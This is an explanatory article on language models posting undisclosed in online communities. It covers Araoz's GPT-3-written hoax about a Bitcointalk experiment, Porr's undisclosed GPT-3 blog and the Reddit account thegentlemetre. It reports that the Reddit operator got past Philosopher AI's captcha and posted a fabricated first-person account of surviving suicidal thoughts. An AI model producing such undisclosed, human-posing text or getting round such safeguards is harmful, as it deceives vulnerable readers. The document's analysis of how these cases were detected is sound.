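# Undisclosed language models in online communities, and the 2020 bitcoin-forum experiment that never took place

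## Did GPT-3 post on a bitcoin forum in 2020?

GPT-3 did not post on a bitcoin forum in 2020, according to the man who published the story. On 18 July 2020, the Argentine software developer Manuel Araoz put an article on his website about GPT-3, OpenAI's new text-writing program. In it he appeared to describe how GPT-3 had joined discussions on Bitcointalk, a large forum for bitcoin enthusiasts, and won admirers there. Further down the page, he admitted that GPT-3 had written the article and that he had never carried out the experiment.

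GPT-3 is a language model, a program that can write because it was trained on text to predict what comes next. Anyone with access to such a program can use it to post in an online community. An undisclosed participant is an account whose posts come from a language model while the other members assume that a person wrote them. The undisclosed participant on Bitcointalk in Araoz's article was fictional, but GPT-3 did post unannounced elsewhere later in 2020, and researchers have since deliberately placed language models in online communities.

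### How a language model continues a prompt

A user gives the model a prompt, a text to continue or answer. The model works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often words or parts of words. It uses the prompt to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the text reaches a set length or the model produces an end marker.

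The software can introduce randomness when it chooses each token. Suppose a prompt breaks off at "the price of bitcoin will", and the model gives "rise" a probability of 60 percent, "fall" 30 percent and "crash" 10 percent (the figures are made up). If the software always takes the most likely token, the continuation is the same every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, "fall" appears in about three runs out of ten, and the text after it changes too, because each later prediction depends on that word.

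A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the three figures stay the same. At 0.5, they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and as the temperature nears zero, the most likely word's probability approaches 100 percent. OpenAI's service draws at random by default, as a reply in the developers' forum thread *Getting inconsistent results with same prompts* explains, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may well get two different texts. A person can therefore generate several outputs and publish only the one they judge best.

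Less than two months before Araoz's article, OpenAI's researchers had presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Most of GPT-3's training text came from 2016 to 2019 versions of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The rest came from other web pages, books and English Wikipedia. The researchers tested the model without training it further, by putting instructions and examples into the prompt. The prompt and the model's output together could not exceed 2,048 tokens.

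GPT-3 takes in text and returns text. It has no forum account and cannot open one, so a person or another program has to post its output.

### Who could use GPT-3 in July 2020

Few people could do that. OpenAI (2020) kept the model on its own computers and on 11 June announced a private test of an interface through which outsiders could send prompts and receive completions. People had to apply for access. The company said it didn't release the model itself because it wanted the revenue, the largest models were too expensive for most others to run, and it wanted to be able to cut off misuse. It said it would end customers' access for uses such as spam and astroturfing, which is the faking of grassroots opinion. A real experiment like the one in Araoz's article might have violated that policy.

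At first only a few companies and researchers had access, according to the newsletter issue Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, and people on the waiting list were then invited over several weeks. Araoz received his invitation in the middle of this period. MIT Technology Review's report of 20 July, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, dated the start of the "drip-feeding" to the previous week. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) pointed out that people could also pay five dollars to use a version of the model inside AI Dungeon, a storytelling game, though without all the features that the invited testers had. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September. It abolished the waiting list in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

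### The forum and the developer

Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, founded the message board Bitcointalk in November 2009. Its members discuss the software, mining (the computing work that secures the currency and earns new coins), trading and economics, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *BitcoinTalk*. In 2011 the board moved to its own web address to make clear that it was unofficial. It had 2,798,000 members in June 2020, according to an archived copy of the wiki page. *Multi-channel discourse as an indicator for Bitcoin price and volume movements* (2018) calls it "by far the biggest Bitcoin-related forum", and *Interplay between Cryptocurrency Transactions and Online Financial Forums* (2024) cites the forum's own figure of about 8,000 new posts a day. At that rate the forum gets close to 250,000 posts a month, and one more member posting once a day would be very hard to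 notice from outside.

Readers who knew Araoz's name could easily have pictured him on Bitcointalk, because he had a history in cryptocurrency. CoinDesk (2014) described him as the Buenos Aires developer behind Proof of Existence, a service that lets people show a document existed at a certain time without revealing its contents. He later co-founded and served as chief technology officer of OpenZeppelin, which maintains a widely known open-source library for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).

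### What the article claims

The article's first-person narrator appears to be Araoz. He posts about one technology topic every day in May, alternating between his own words and a GPT-3 paraphrase of his previous post. He takes no special care to make GPT-3's posts blend in. He chooses Bitcointalk because it is popular and varied, and because he has followed it for years and knows the answers to many of the questions there, so he can compare GPT-3's comments with what he would have written. Another reason is that the forum has many people he dislikes, and he expects them to be especially excited by a newcomer who seems intelligent.

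In the story, GPT-3's posts attract "lots of positive attention" and new followers. Members suggest that the author must be intelligent, or perhaps sarcastic, and has found subtle patterns in what they write. When the narrator posts as himself, people often accuse him of being a bot because he is so quick and accurate. The people, posts and reactions are all fictional. Had the account existed, it would have posted GPT-3's writing without disclosure for about half the month, in about fifteen posts.

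The narrator is also oddly unsure how good his system is. After reporting its popularity, he says that its replies are usually not relevant "or even grammatically correct", and that a convincing version would probably need many years of training. Elsewhere he predicts that people will use GPT-3 to pass off texts as a notable person's work, and that talented amateurs will rush to build similar models for mock news, advertising, politics and propaganda.

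### The confession, and how the text came about

Under the next heading, which mentions "the fun part", Araoz states that he did not write the article above it, ran no experiments on Bitcointalk, and had not used the forum in years. He had received access to GPT-3 the day before. He asks readers whether they recognised the model's writing and presents the whole page as a demonstration of what it can do.

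He also prints his prompt. It starts with the biography from his website's front page, which covered his computer science degree, his home in Buenos Aires, his work on cryptocurrencies, machine learning and robotics, his time at OpenZeppelin, and his studies at the time, including music and neuroscience. Below that he typed what looks like the top of a blog entry, with the date 18 July 2020, the title "OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin" and the tags tech, machine-learning and hacking. In a two-sentence summary, he promised to share his early experiments with GPT-3 and give reasons for thinking the model as disruptive as blockchain technology. The prompt ended with the label "Full text:".

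This largely explains why the article is about an experiment. After a title, a summary promising experiments, and that label, the most likely continuation is the body of the entry, which will probably report some experiments. The prediction would be the same whether or not any had taken place. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, a survey of the model's commercial uses, observes that only the "fortuitous alignment of its textual statistics" inclines its output towards the truth. The prompt does not mention a forum. Bitcointalk first appears in the model's continuation, and it is an easy guess for an entry by a cryptocurrency developer with "bitcoin" in the title.

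Araoz says he ran the prompt several times, fewer than ten, until the style somewhat matched his own. He then copied the output word for word, changing only spacing and formatting, and added a cover picture. He wrote the title and summary on the published page as part of the prompt. By his account, GPT-3 wrote everything from there to the confession.

He chose text for its style, without considering accuracy. For a later piece, an openly labelled interview between maraoz, his online name, and an imaginary Albert Einstein, he set his own lines in bold and tried to check GPT-3's answers, generating a new one whenever he thought it had got a fact wrong. Under that rule, he would have had to discard the entire Bitcointalk article.

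### How far the account can be checked

All of this rests on Araoz's word, though some parts have more support than others. The dates support his confession that there was no experiment. OpenAI announced its private test on 11 June, so an outsider who posted GPT-3's text throughout May would have needed access before the company publicly offered any. A few early partners may have had it, but Araoz says he got his in July. The story's dates are also inconsistent, since the narrator places his posts in May but later says that the exchanges he is showing date from "the last few days". He refers readers to a table of results and then to screenshots, but neither appears. He also gives no user name that would let anyone look up the posts.

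Other errors suggest that a model did write the text. The narrator calls GPT-3's two predecessors "PTB and OpenAI GPT-2". PTB is the Penn Tree Bank, which is a dataset, not a model. Brown and colleagues used its text, which predates the modern web, to measure how well GPT-3 predicts words. The narrator also says OpenAI released GPT-3 "into the open-source wild", but the company had declined to release it as open source. He calls OpenAI a non-profit, although it had restructured as a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, as Dale recounts. A developer with Araoz's background could have made one of these mistakes, but together they look more like the work of a program whose training text ended in 2019, before anything about GPT-3 had been published. A person could also have planted them.

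The number of attempts, nine, is plausible but harder to assess. Dale says people usually produced impressive GPT-3 examples by running a prompt a few times and keeping the best result. Dale also cites the writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that GPT-3 needed about five samples of fiction to produce one worth showing off, while GPT-2 had needed a hundred. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of being good enough, and the attempts are independent, nine attempts produce at least one success about 87 percent of the time. On the day Araoz published, Willison (2020) quoted a higher figure from the programmer Max Woolf, who had found 30 to 40 percent of GPT-3's tweets usable as comedy. Branwen's estimate is the better guide because a tweet is much easier to write than an article of several hundred words, although it concerns fiction rather than articles.

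No outsider can confirm that Araoz left GPT-3's wording unchanged. Light editing would leave no trace in the finished text, and he published neither the drafts he rejected nor a recording of the session. One reader in a Daily WTF forum thread, *OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin*, thought of asking him for a recording. Rerunning the prompt would not settle the question either, because with random sampling on, the same model would almost certainly have produced a different article, perhaps one with no forum in it.

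## Why was the invented experiment believed, and what can it show?

Araoz's article could lead a reader to believe, falsely, that Araoz had written it and that GPT-3 had posted on Bitcointalk. His confession corrects both beliefs, but a reader who learned only that a machine wrote the article could still believe the forum posts were real. There were good reasons to doubt them even before the confession.

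### Signs in the text

Some of the errors were clear only to readers who had followed the field and knew that PTB was a dataset, or that posts made in May came too early. The release dates were easy to find, though. Chen and Chokshi (2020) went over them on 29 July in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

A subtler mistake concerns how GPT-3 learns. The narrator likes Bitcointalk because it has lots of posts "for GPT-3 to study and learn from", but early testers could not train the model on anything. According to one person's summary of the documentation, reproduced in AIhub's collection of tweets about GPT-3, users could not fine-tune the models (train them further on their own texts) and could basically only enter text and have the model predict what came next. GPT-3 could have used only the parts of a forum discussion that somebody pasted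 into the prompt.

An attentive reader could have caught the other signs. The table and screenshots are missing, and the narrator says the popular replies were often irrelevant or ungrammatical. His method changes partway through. At first GPT-3 paraphrases his previous post every other day, but a few paragraphs later it is replying to people in several threads. He calls GPT-3 an early prototype, not comparable to "a real, trained AI", although OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words. In the last sentence before the confession, he writes that he is "merely imagining" what such a system might achieve with a talented human operator, which, taken literally, reveals that he made the experiment up.

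A charitable reader can explain most of this. Perhaps the table failed to load, and perhaps the forum's members mistook bad grammar for wit, since in the story they wonder whether the poster is being sarcastic. People supply explanations like these all the time when they read blogs, and they are usually right to.

### Why a fluent report gets past them

The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this habit the truth default. In his theory, people assume a message is honest until something makes them suspicious. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary written from this perspective, argues that the habit serves people well because most communication is honest. The drawback is that when nobody raises the possibility of deception, it "often does not come to mind", and people catch almost no lies as they hear them.

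Araoz's page gave readers few reasons to be suspicious. It was on his real website, under his real name, and the subject suited him. The narrator also admits to things that someone making up a story to boast might leave out, such as his dislike of many forum members and the poor quality of GPT-3's replies. Such admissions tend to make a report sound more honest, although here they were part of the made-up story.

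Some evidence suggests that internet users are not generally gullible. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who more often rejected true information than accepted falsehoods. But such studies typically ask people to judge whether items are accurate, which prompts them to consider that an item might be false. Someone who opened Araoz's page to learn about a new program had no such prompt. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with the truth default, which seems to describe a casual blog reader better.

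Readers also miss errors they know enough to catch. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated the effect, warned participants that some questions might be distorted. They still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3 percent of the time, although they knew the correct name. When the researchers moved "Moses" to the start of a statement and asked whether it was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5 percent.

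"PTB" appears in brackets in the middle of a long sentence about something else, where an error is easy to miss. But the illusion explains only part of what happened, because it affects people who know the right answer, and most of Araoz's readers had probably never heard of PTB. It better explains how a reader who knew that OpenAI was keeping GPT-3 on its own computers could still overlook the phrase "open-source wild".

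Fluency may have helped too, but the evidence is weaker. *Is less readable liked better?* describes an experiment in which Song and Schwarz printed the Moses question in a hard-to-read font, and more participants noticed the error. Other studies have found the opposite. A difficult font is also quite different from difficult prose. Some of Araoz's readers also found his article awkward.

### What readers said

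One of them was a member of the Daily WTF forum, a discussion board for programmers. In the thread *OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin*, he answered no to Araoz's question about whether readers had recognised the machine's writing. The article had struck him as oddly worded, but no odder than other sensationalist writing. He believed the forum story partly because he already assumed that people on a bitcoin forum were idiots, and fooling them did not seem far-fetched.

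Others in the thread doubted the confession instead. One could not believe that software had put "researched journalism" in scare quotes on its own, and thought that Araoz had edited so heavily that he deserved to be called a co-author. When someone suggested that the training text had been chosen to produce scare quotes, the first commenter objected that they would then have appeared more than once. But the article also puts quotation marks around "bot", "AI" and "AI revolution". The scare quotes are weak evidence of human editing, because a model that predicts each word from the preceding text will often repeat a pattern once it has appeared.

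Another member suspected cherry-picking, joking that it would be easier to generate 100 articles and pick the best than to film 100 attempts. Someone else asked how many tries it would take to get a half-decent article. By then members had become so suspicious that when one posted nonsense about ants and beans, another declared it to be confirmed GPT-3 output.

A writer for the technology blog ArnoldIT guessed before reaching the end that a machine had written the article. In *An Experiment with OpenAI Text Generator* (2020), she says she became suspicious because the text was repetitive and a few passages were awkward. She adds that she might not have suspected anything if the article had been about another subject. In Levine's terms, the topic was the trigger, because an article about a program that imitates human writing gives readers a reason to wonder who wrote it.

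### How the story travelled

The cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph ran a headline that presented GPT-3's success on the forum as real, although the text underneath explained the joke. On AITopics, a site that collects material about artificial intelligence, an excerpt from the article stops before the confession. Anyone who saw only the headline or the excerpt would not have learned that the experiment was invented.

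*Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media* notes that users sometimes react to a post and its preview without opening the article. *Effect of Source Type and Protective Message on the Critical Evaluation*, a study of news messages on Facebook, notes that people often share disinformation after reading an attractive title but perhaps not the whole text. Neither paper studied Araoz's article, so it is unknown how many people believed the false story without reading all of it.

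The developer news site Changelog seems to have seen the danger that readers would miss the ending. When it linked to *OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since Bitcoin*, it quoted one of the article's predictions and advised readers to "stick around until the end". It did not reveal the surprise, so the advice helped only readers who clicked through and followed it.

Several outlets reported Araoz's confession that GPT-3 had written the article but left out his admission that he had run no experiment. CryptoSlate's *The biggest thing since Bitcoin?* praised the post, despite its errors, for doing "a good job of breaking down what GPT-3 is", then revealed that GPT-3 had written it. Global Crypto called the article's forecast of mock news and propaganda "extremely valid". It also said that GPT-3 had proclaimed itself the biggest thing since bitcoin, although Araoz had typed that title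 himself. None of these outlets repeated the forum story, but they treated the article as a reliable guide to GPT-3 after learning that it demonstrated GPT-3's ability to make things up.

ArnoldIT made the reverse mistake, telling its readers that the tale was fictional but setting it in "a Reddit forum". The error did little harm by itself, but within three weeks of publication the invented experiment had two reported locations, Bitcointalk and Reddit, and a search of either would not have found the posts.

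### What nine drafts can prove

The day before Araoz published, Sarris (2020) warned in *Commentdämmerung* that people were sharing hand-picked GPT-3 texts, which looked better than the model's average output. He had spent a day reading a lot of GPT-3's output and was unimpressed. He also mentioned authors who had GPT-3 write for them and then revealed it, so Araoz's trick was already familiar.

A short calculation shows how much selecting among drafts raises the chance of getting a passable one. Let *p* be the chance that a single draft is passable, and assume that drafts succeed or fail independently. Each draft fails with probability 1 − *p*, so nine drafts (the maximum under Araoz's account) all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁹. The chance of getting at least one passable draft is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹.

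| Share of drafts that are passable | Chance of at least one in nine tries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (Branwen's estimate for GPT-3's fiction) | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 (his figure for GPT-2) | 9% |

Getting a passable article is about ten times as likely at the GPT-3 rate as at the GPT-2 rate, so Araoz's page is decent evidence that the new model was better than the old one. It is very weak evidence of how reliable the new model was, because getting a passable article is only 1.4 times as likely when one draft in five is passable as when one in ten is.

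An account that keeps posting would need far more good drafts. In the story, GPT-3 supplies about fifteen posts in a month. If one draft in five were passable and the narrator always posted the first, he could expect three passable posts. If he generated up to nine drafts per post and stopped at the first good one, he could expect thirteen, but he would have to read about 65 drafts. Forum posts are shorter than articles, so the real success rate might well be higher. But the narrator's lack of special care sounds much more like posting the first draft each time. Araoz did select the article, so its quality is poor support for the story it tells.

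The assumption that drafts are independent is also doubtful, because drafts from one prompt share its faults. In *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Sabeti (2020) ran four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story and printed the first five results for each. He promised no cherry-picking, but left out 4 of 24 tries because GPT-3 had produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. He found that small changes to a prompt could make a radical difference to the quality. Depending on the prompt, all nine of Araoz's drafts might have failed, or he may have had several good ones to choose from.

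An editor can improve generated text much more by selecting passages than by selecting whole drafts. Dale criticises the Guardian for selecting passages in September 2020, when it published an essay under a headline that credited a robot with the entire article. GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the editors had combined the best parts of each. Suppose an essay has five passages and each has a 70 percent chance of coming out well (an invented figure). All five will come out well in only about 17 percent of drafts. An editor who can choose from eight versions of each passage is almost certain to find a good version of all five. The Daily WTF members' suspicion of editing matters because, if Araoz did combine drafts, his page is even weaker evidence of what GPT-3 could do unaided.

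### The hoax as evidence about people

The hoax shows that a selected GPT-3 text could fool some readers of a blog, since at least one said they had been fooled. Global Crypto claimed that it was "near impossible for the average person" to tell, but offered no test in support, and the writer at ArnoldIT had been suspicious. We can't calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many people read the page before learning that GPT-3 wrote it, or how many of those were fooled. Araoz did ask his readers whether they had recognised the text as machine-written, but only after telling them that it was.

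The hoax shows nothing about the members of Bitcointalk, because the posts it described never existed. No one can estimate their reactions from those of Araoz's readers either, because those readers had a single finished text under the name of a known developer. Forum members would have had a stranger's posts and could have asked the stranger questions, which might have made the machine easier to catch. But readers are more on guard with an article about GPT-3 than with a thread about bitcoin mining.

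A real test would have had to count the people who read each post. If 30 people read a post and nobody objects, the share of readers inclined to object could still be almost 10 percent, because at that rate a group of 30 would contain no objectors about one time in twenty. If 3,000 people read it and nobody objects, the same reasoning puts the limit at about 0.1 percent.

Even then, readers' silence is weak evidence that they were fooled. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) argues this about a blog that a student filled with GPT-3's articles. A view shows only that somebody clicked on a title, and the student had written the titles. An upvote may be a reward for a good discussion in the comments. Readers who find a text poor or suspicious often just leave, particularly when the blog is new and anonymous. The "positive attention" in Araoz's story would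 have been weak evidence for the same reasons, even if it had been real.

The test would also have needed human posts for comparison, on similar topics and from accounts of similar age. Readers may mistake people for bots, as often happens to Araoz's fictional narrator when he writes as himself. If 2 percent of readers accused GPT-3's posts of being automated and 2 percent accused the human posts too, the accusations would not show that readers could detect GPT-3. An early laboratory test did include this comparison. According to Saylor Academy, 80 Americans judged whether short articles were written by people or by GPT-3, and were wrong 48 percent of the time.

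Suspicion is the hardest thing to record because asking people whether they are suspicious makes them so. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* raises this problem with experiments that ask participants directly about honesty or deception. A researcher on a forum could first log the doubts that members raised unprompted, then wait until the posting had ended to question members about both human and machine posts. The researcher would also have to keep every rejected draft. Otherwise there would be no way to tell how much of the success was due to GPT-3 and how much to its editor.

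## What happened when GPT-3 did post unannounced in 2020?

GPT-3 posted unannounced at least twice in 2020, and both times some readers took it for a person. In late July, within days of Araoz's article, one of the self-help articles that a student had generated with GPT-3 reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. That autumn, somebody connected GPT-3 to a Reddit account, which answered strangers' questions for about a week. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-3, so the mistakes that exposed it are a poor guide to how easily people could detect a language model today.

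### The Adolos blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that GPT-3 could change the way people write, but that most people would not believe this without proof. He had no access to the model. A PhD student who had access would not give him the keys but agreed to run his prompts, so Porr sent each prompt and any changes to the settings by message.

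Porr wrote the headline and introduction of each article, and GPT-3 continued from there. TechTalks reports that he then chose the best of several outputs and pasted it into a blog with very little editing. He published the blog on the newsletter platform Substack under the pen name Adolos. He picked self-help as the subject because it suited GPT-3. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) quotes his view that GPT-3 was "quite good at making pretty language" but not at being logical. He also corrected mistakes that he thought would reveal that a program had written the posts, such as a Bob Dylan quotation credited to Emerson and some simple grammatical errors.

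The first article, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, where members submit links and vote on them, and received 198 points and 71 comments. After about two weeks of near-daily posts, Porr counted more than 26,000 visitors to the blog and about 60 subscribers. The blog's archive, now titled *Nothing but Words* (Porr, 2020), has an entry for 3 August called "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", which seems to be where he told his subscribers that GPT-3 had written the posts. When he relaunched the blog in September, he said in the subtitle that he had written the announcement himself.

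In his account of the experiment, Porr first wrote in capital letters that only one person had noticed. A few paragraphs later he admitted this was a lie. One person had contacted him to ask whether GPT-3 was writing the articles, but several commenters on Hacker News had also guessed it, and other members had voted their comments down.

One of those commenters wrote that the article had no substance and was the work of GPT-3 "or the human equivalent". Another member replied that this was below the belt, and told the commenter to be civil and give reasons. If a person had written the article, the comment was an insult and the rebuke was reasonable. The Hacker News moderator dang said that August that the site's ban on bots covered generated comments. He also noted that members had been accusing each other of being bots since long before GPT-3. Readers therefore had some reason to treat another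 such accusation as rudeness, and downvoting it made later readers less likely to see it.

### What the visits and votes can show

Porr had written the headline that people clicked and voted on, which casts doubt on many news outlets' claim that the visitors and votes proved GPT-3 had fooled thousands of people. TechTalks found another reason for doubt in the comments. Only one of the 22 threads endorsed the article's points. In most of the others, members shared their own experiences of procrastination, and some debated the title. One person who offered advice mentioned that they hadn't read the article yet.

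The blog's other articles attracted much less interest. TechTalks found few shares of them on Twitter, and many of the accounts that had shared the successful article were bots that repost whatever is popular on Hacker News. The five articles dated from 26 July to 1 August in the archive of *Nothing but Words* have between one and six likes each. So most of the 26,000 visitors probably came for a single article while it was near the top of Hacker News.

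Another blogger with access to GPT-3 did the reverse of Porr and used the model to write headlines for blog posts. This person had been submitting links to Hacker News since 2017 without getting more than one point. The first post with a generated headline got 229 points and 126 comments in a day. Over three weeks, the blogger reached the front page five times and drew 37,000 visitors, more than Porr had. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the posts may have been better than the earlier ones, but it supports the suspicion that a post's success on Hacker News can depend mostly on its headline, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

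Some readers were probably fooled. Several commenters had clearly read the article, because they quoted sentences from it and disputed them. One supposed that people who write such posts are generally productive, but hit a small problem, stop thinking about it, and then write a blog post recommending that others do the same. That reader had formed a picture of the writer's life and habits, which is much better evidence of deception than a click, but such comments are evidence about only a handful of people.

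The detection rate depends almost entirely on whom one counts. If everyone who visited the blog could have written to Porr, one in 26,000 detected the machine. On Hacker News, four of the 71 comments, or about one in eighteen, named GPT-3 as the author. In a fifth comment, someone asked whether GPT-3 was the biggest thing since bitcoin, presumably a nod to Araoz's title. Using the one-in-26,000 rate means counting every silent visitor as fooled, including those who left after two sentences. The Hacker News rate covers only people who cared enough to comment, and some of the four may have been joking.

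TechTalks also wondered whether Porr had done more of the writing than he admitted. In one of the weaker articles, a paragraph begins with a remark about the plateaus the author has overcome since starting "this blog". GPT-3 could have produced this remark without any information about where Porr would publish the text, because his introductions were written as the openings of blog posts. A likely continuation of a blog post may well mention the blog, just as the likely continuation of Araoz's prompt reported some experiments. The successful article was visibly better than the others, which is harder to interpret. The difference could come from editing, a better introduction or chance, and Porr did not publish the settings and rejected drafts that might have shown which.

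Something similar happened on Hacker News after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Content authored by ChatGPT front pages*, an article about the creator economy reached the front page and started a healthy discussion before someone remarked that its prose was stilted and repetitive. This time another member followed up on the suspicion, and the poster admitted that ChatGPT had written the article.

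### The account thegentlemetre

For about a week in early autumn 2020, an account called thegentlemetre used GPT-3 to answer many questions on r/AskReddit, a section of Reddit with more than 30 million users where anyone can answer open questions. It also posted on AskScience, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*.

The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) puts the bot's speed at one post a minute. That can only describe bursts, because the account left hundreds of comments in a week, and posting every minute would have produced about 10,000. Gizmodo measured the delay before an answer and found that long replies sometimes appeared within a minute of the question.

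The quality of the account's posts varied. When someone asked what people had most recently bought to keep up with the Joneses, the reply began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." When someone asked for a story that would keep people awake, the account wrote a few simple paragraphs about the Illuminati secretly controlling governments. Gizmodo's reporter would easily have believed that an average Reddit user wrote them. The account's most popular comment was a story about people living in elevator shafts, and some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes.

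In a much more serious exchange, a user asked formerly suicidal people for advice, and thegentlemetre answered in the first person. The comment described repeated thoughts of suicide and credited parents, teachers and friends with the writer's survival. As far as is known, none of this had happened to anyone behind the account, and GPT-3 had simply generated a plausible answer to the question. By the time The Next Web reported on it, the comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies.

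These votes are somewhat better evidence than the votes on Porr's article, because Reddit users see a comment's text when they vote on it. The replies are better evidence still, since people rarely respond with sympathy to an account of depression that they know a machine wrote. However, The Next Web recorded the vote count after other users had exposed the account, so some of the votes may have come from people who knew a machine had written the comments.

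### How Reddit users traced the account

The account's posting speed gave it away first. A Reddit user asked, in a post that has since disappeared, "How does this user post so many large, deep posts so rapidly". The comment about suicide is about 200 words long, and someone typing 40 words a minute would need five minutes to write it without stopping to think. A person might match the account's speed by pasting in prepared answers, but the account was answering questions that strangers had only just asked.

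The software engineer Philip Winston came across that post and read the account's comments. He wrote on his blog, in a passage that The Next Web quotes, that they reminded him of GPT-3's writing. According to The Independent, he thought their quality was "incredibly good" and beyond any machine of a few years earlier. He also seems to have considered the simpler explanation that the account was copying other people's text. *A bot fools humans on Reddit*, a Physics Forums discussion of his blog post, mentions that he found no sign of plagiarism.

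Winston took his suspicion to a section of Reddit devoted to GPT-3, where members knew how the model tended to write and which products used it. A user called Wiskkey noticed that the comments were structured like the output of Philosopher AI, an app that used GPT-3 to answer users' questions with short essays. Gizmodo explains that the app stopped at six paragraphs, and thegentlemetre's answers tended to be six paragraphs long. In a comment about H. P. Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu, the abbreviation "Phil. AI" also appeared twice in the middle of the text, apparently because the app had left a label in its output.

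Wiskkey alerted the app's developer, Murat Ayfer, who confirmed that the text came from Philosopher AI. He said that the app's bot detection seemed to be broken and that he was fixing it immediately. Ayfer later told Gizmodo that the operator had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to find a way of sending questions without passing the app's captcha, a test meant to keep automated programs out.

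The long comments stopped once Ayfer closed the gap. The Next Web reported on 7 October that the account had stopped posting, but Gizmodo later saw two new replies, each a single sentence. When one user remarked that the bot would not do so well on a forum for adults, the account answered, "You're probably right." By then the operator was probably typing by hand. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 120* lists them as unknown.

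Reports disagree about whether the bot went unnoticed. The Independent says it posted for more than a week before anyone realised what it was. Gizmodo says many commenters talked to it as if it were a person, but plenty of others called it out as a bot. The second version is more believable because it is based on the comment threads. The accusations had no effect until somebody took them to people who could check. Tracing the account therefore took more than a week, but individual readers recognised the bot sooner.

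### How much a person chose, and what gave GPT-3 away

Porr picked a subject in which vagueness does little harm, wrote the part of each article that most people saw, chose among drafts, and corrected errors. On Reddit, nobody seems to have read the comments before they were posted, since the stray "Phil. AI" labels were left in. The comments by thegentlemetre, some convincing and some very odd, are therefore much better evidence of what GPT-3 could do without an editor.

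Selection still happened after the comments were posted, though. Users voted for the comments they liked, Reddit showed those to more people, and journalists quoted the most striking ones. A reader who knows only the story about the elevator shafts and the reply about suicide has seen two of the most successful comments out of hundreds. If an account posts enough, its audience selects the successful posts, as Porr did by hand.

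The deceived readers also had different things at stake. Most of Porr's readers lost at most a few minutes to empty productivity advice. His subscribers had a little more reason to feel cheated, because they had signed up to hear from a writer who did not exist. On r/AskReddit, people offered sympathy to an invented person with a history of suicidal thoughts, and others may have taken comfort from advice they believed came from a survivor.

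Prose style raised suspicion in both cases, but it identified the machine only on Reddit. The blog published about one article a day, which a human could easily manage, so Hacker News readers had only the writing to judge by. If some said it sounded like GPT-3, others could reply that plenty of people write that way. On Reddit, the speed of posting had already ruled out most innocent explanations. The investigators then found traces of a specific product, whose developer could confirm the match. Only Porr, his helper or OpenAI could have confirmed that GPT-3 wrote the Adolos posts.

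The operator could easily have removed these advantages by waiting ten minutes before each reply and deleting the labels. Winston and Wiskkey would then have had little evidence except the style and the six paragraphs. The Next Web similarly warned at the time that future impostors might conceal themselves better.

### What OpenAI told its testers

OpenAI's public rules did not mention automated posting. A copy of its announcement page from 31 July, while Porr's blog was running, says the company would cut off access for uses "that cause physical or mental harm to people", such as harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, astroturfing and spam. Porr deceived his readers intentionally, but on a strict reading deception counted only if it caused harm, and it is hard to argue that his articles did. It is much easier to argue that the Reddit comment about suicide was harmful.

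OpenAI revised the page on 18 September, shortly before thegentlemetre became known. The new version covered emotional and psychological harm, and uses intended to cause harm even if they had not yet done so. It also put more responsibility on people who built products with GPT-3, who had to pass a review before launch. OpenAI asked them how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how they would deal with misuse. It could end access for applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

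The page suggested several such safeguards, including limits on who could use an application, limits on the length of its output, active monitoring, and keeping "a human in the loop". Philosopher AI had at least two protections, the captcha and the six-paragraph cap. The captcha failed to stop the operator from running the app without a human in the loop, and the cap did not prevent the posting, although it helped Wiskkey recognise the app.

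Both cases also got around the vetting of testers, which OpenAI relied on heavily. In July, OpenAI said it had individually vetted the users of its private test. But it had not vetted Porr, who borrowed a PhD student's access, or the Reddit operator, who broke in through Ayfer's app. Coincidentally, OpenAI's page named Reddit among the companies taking part in the test.

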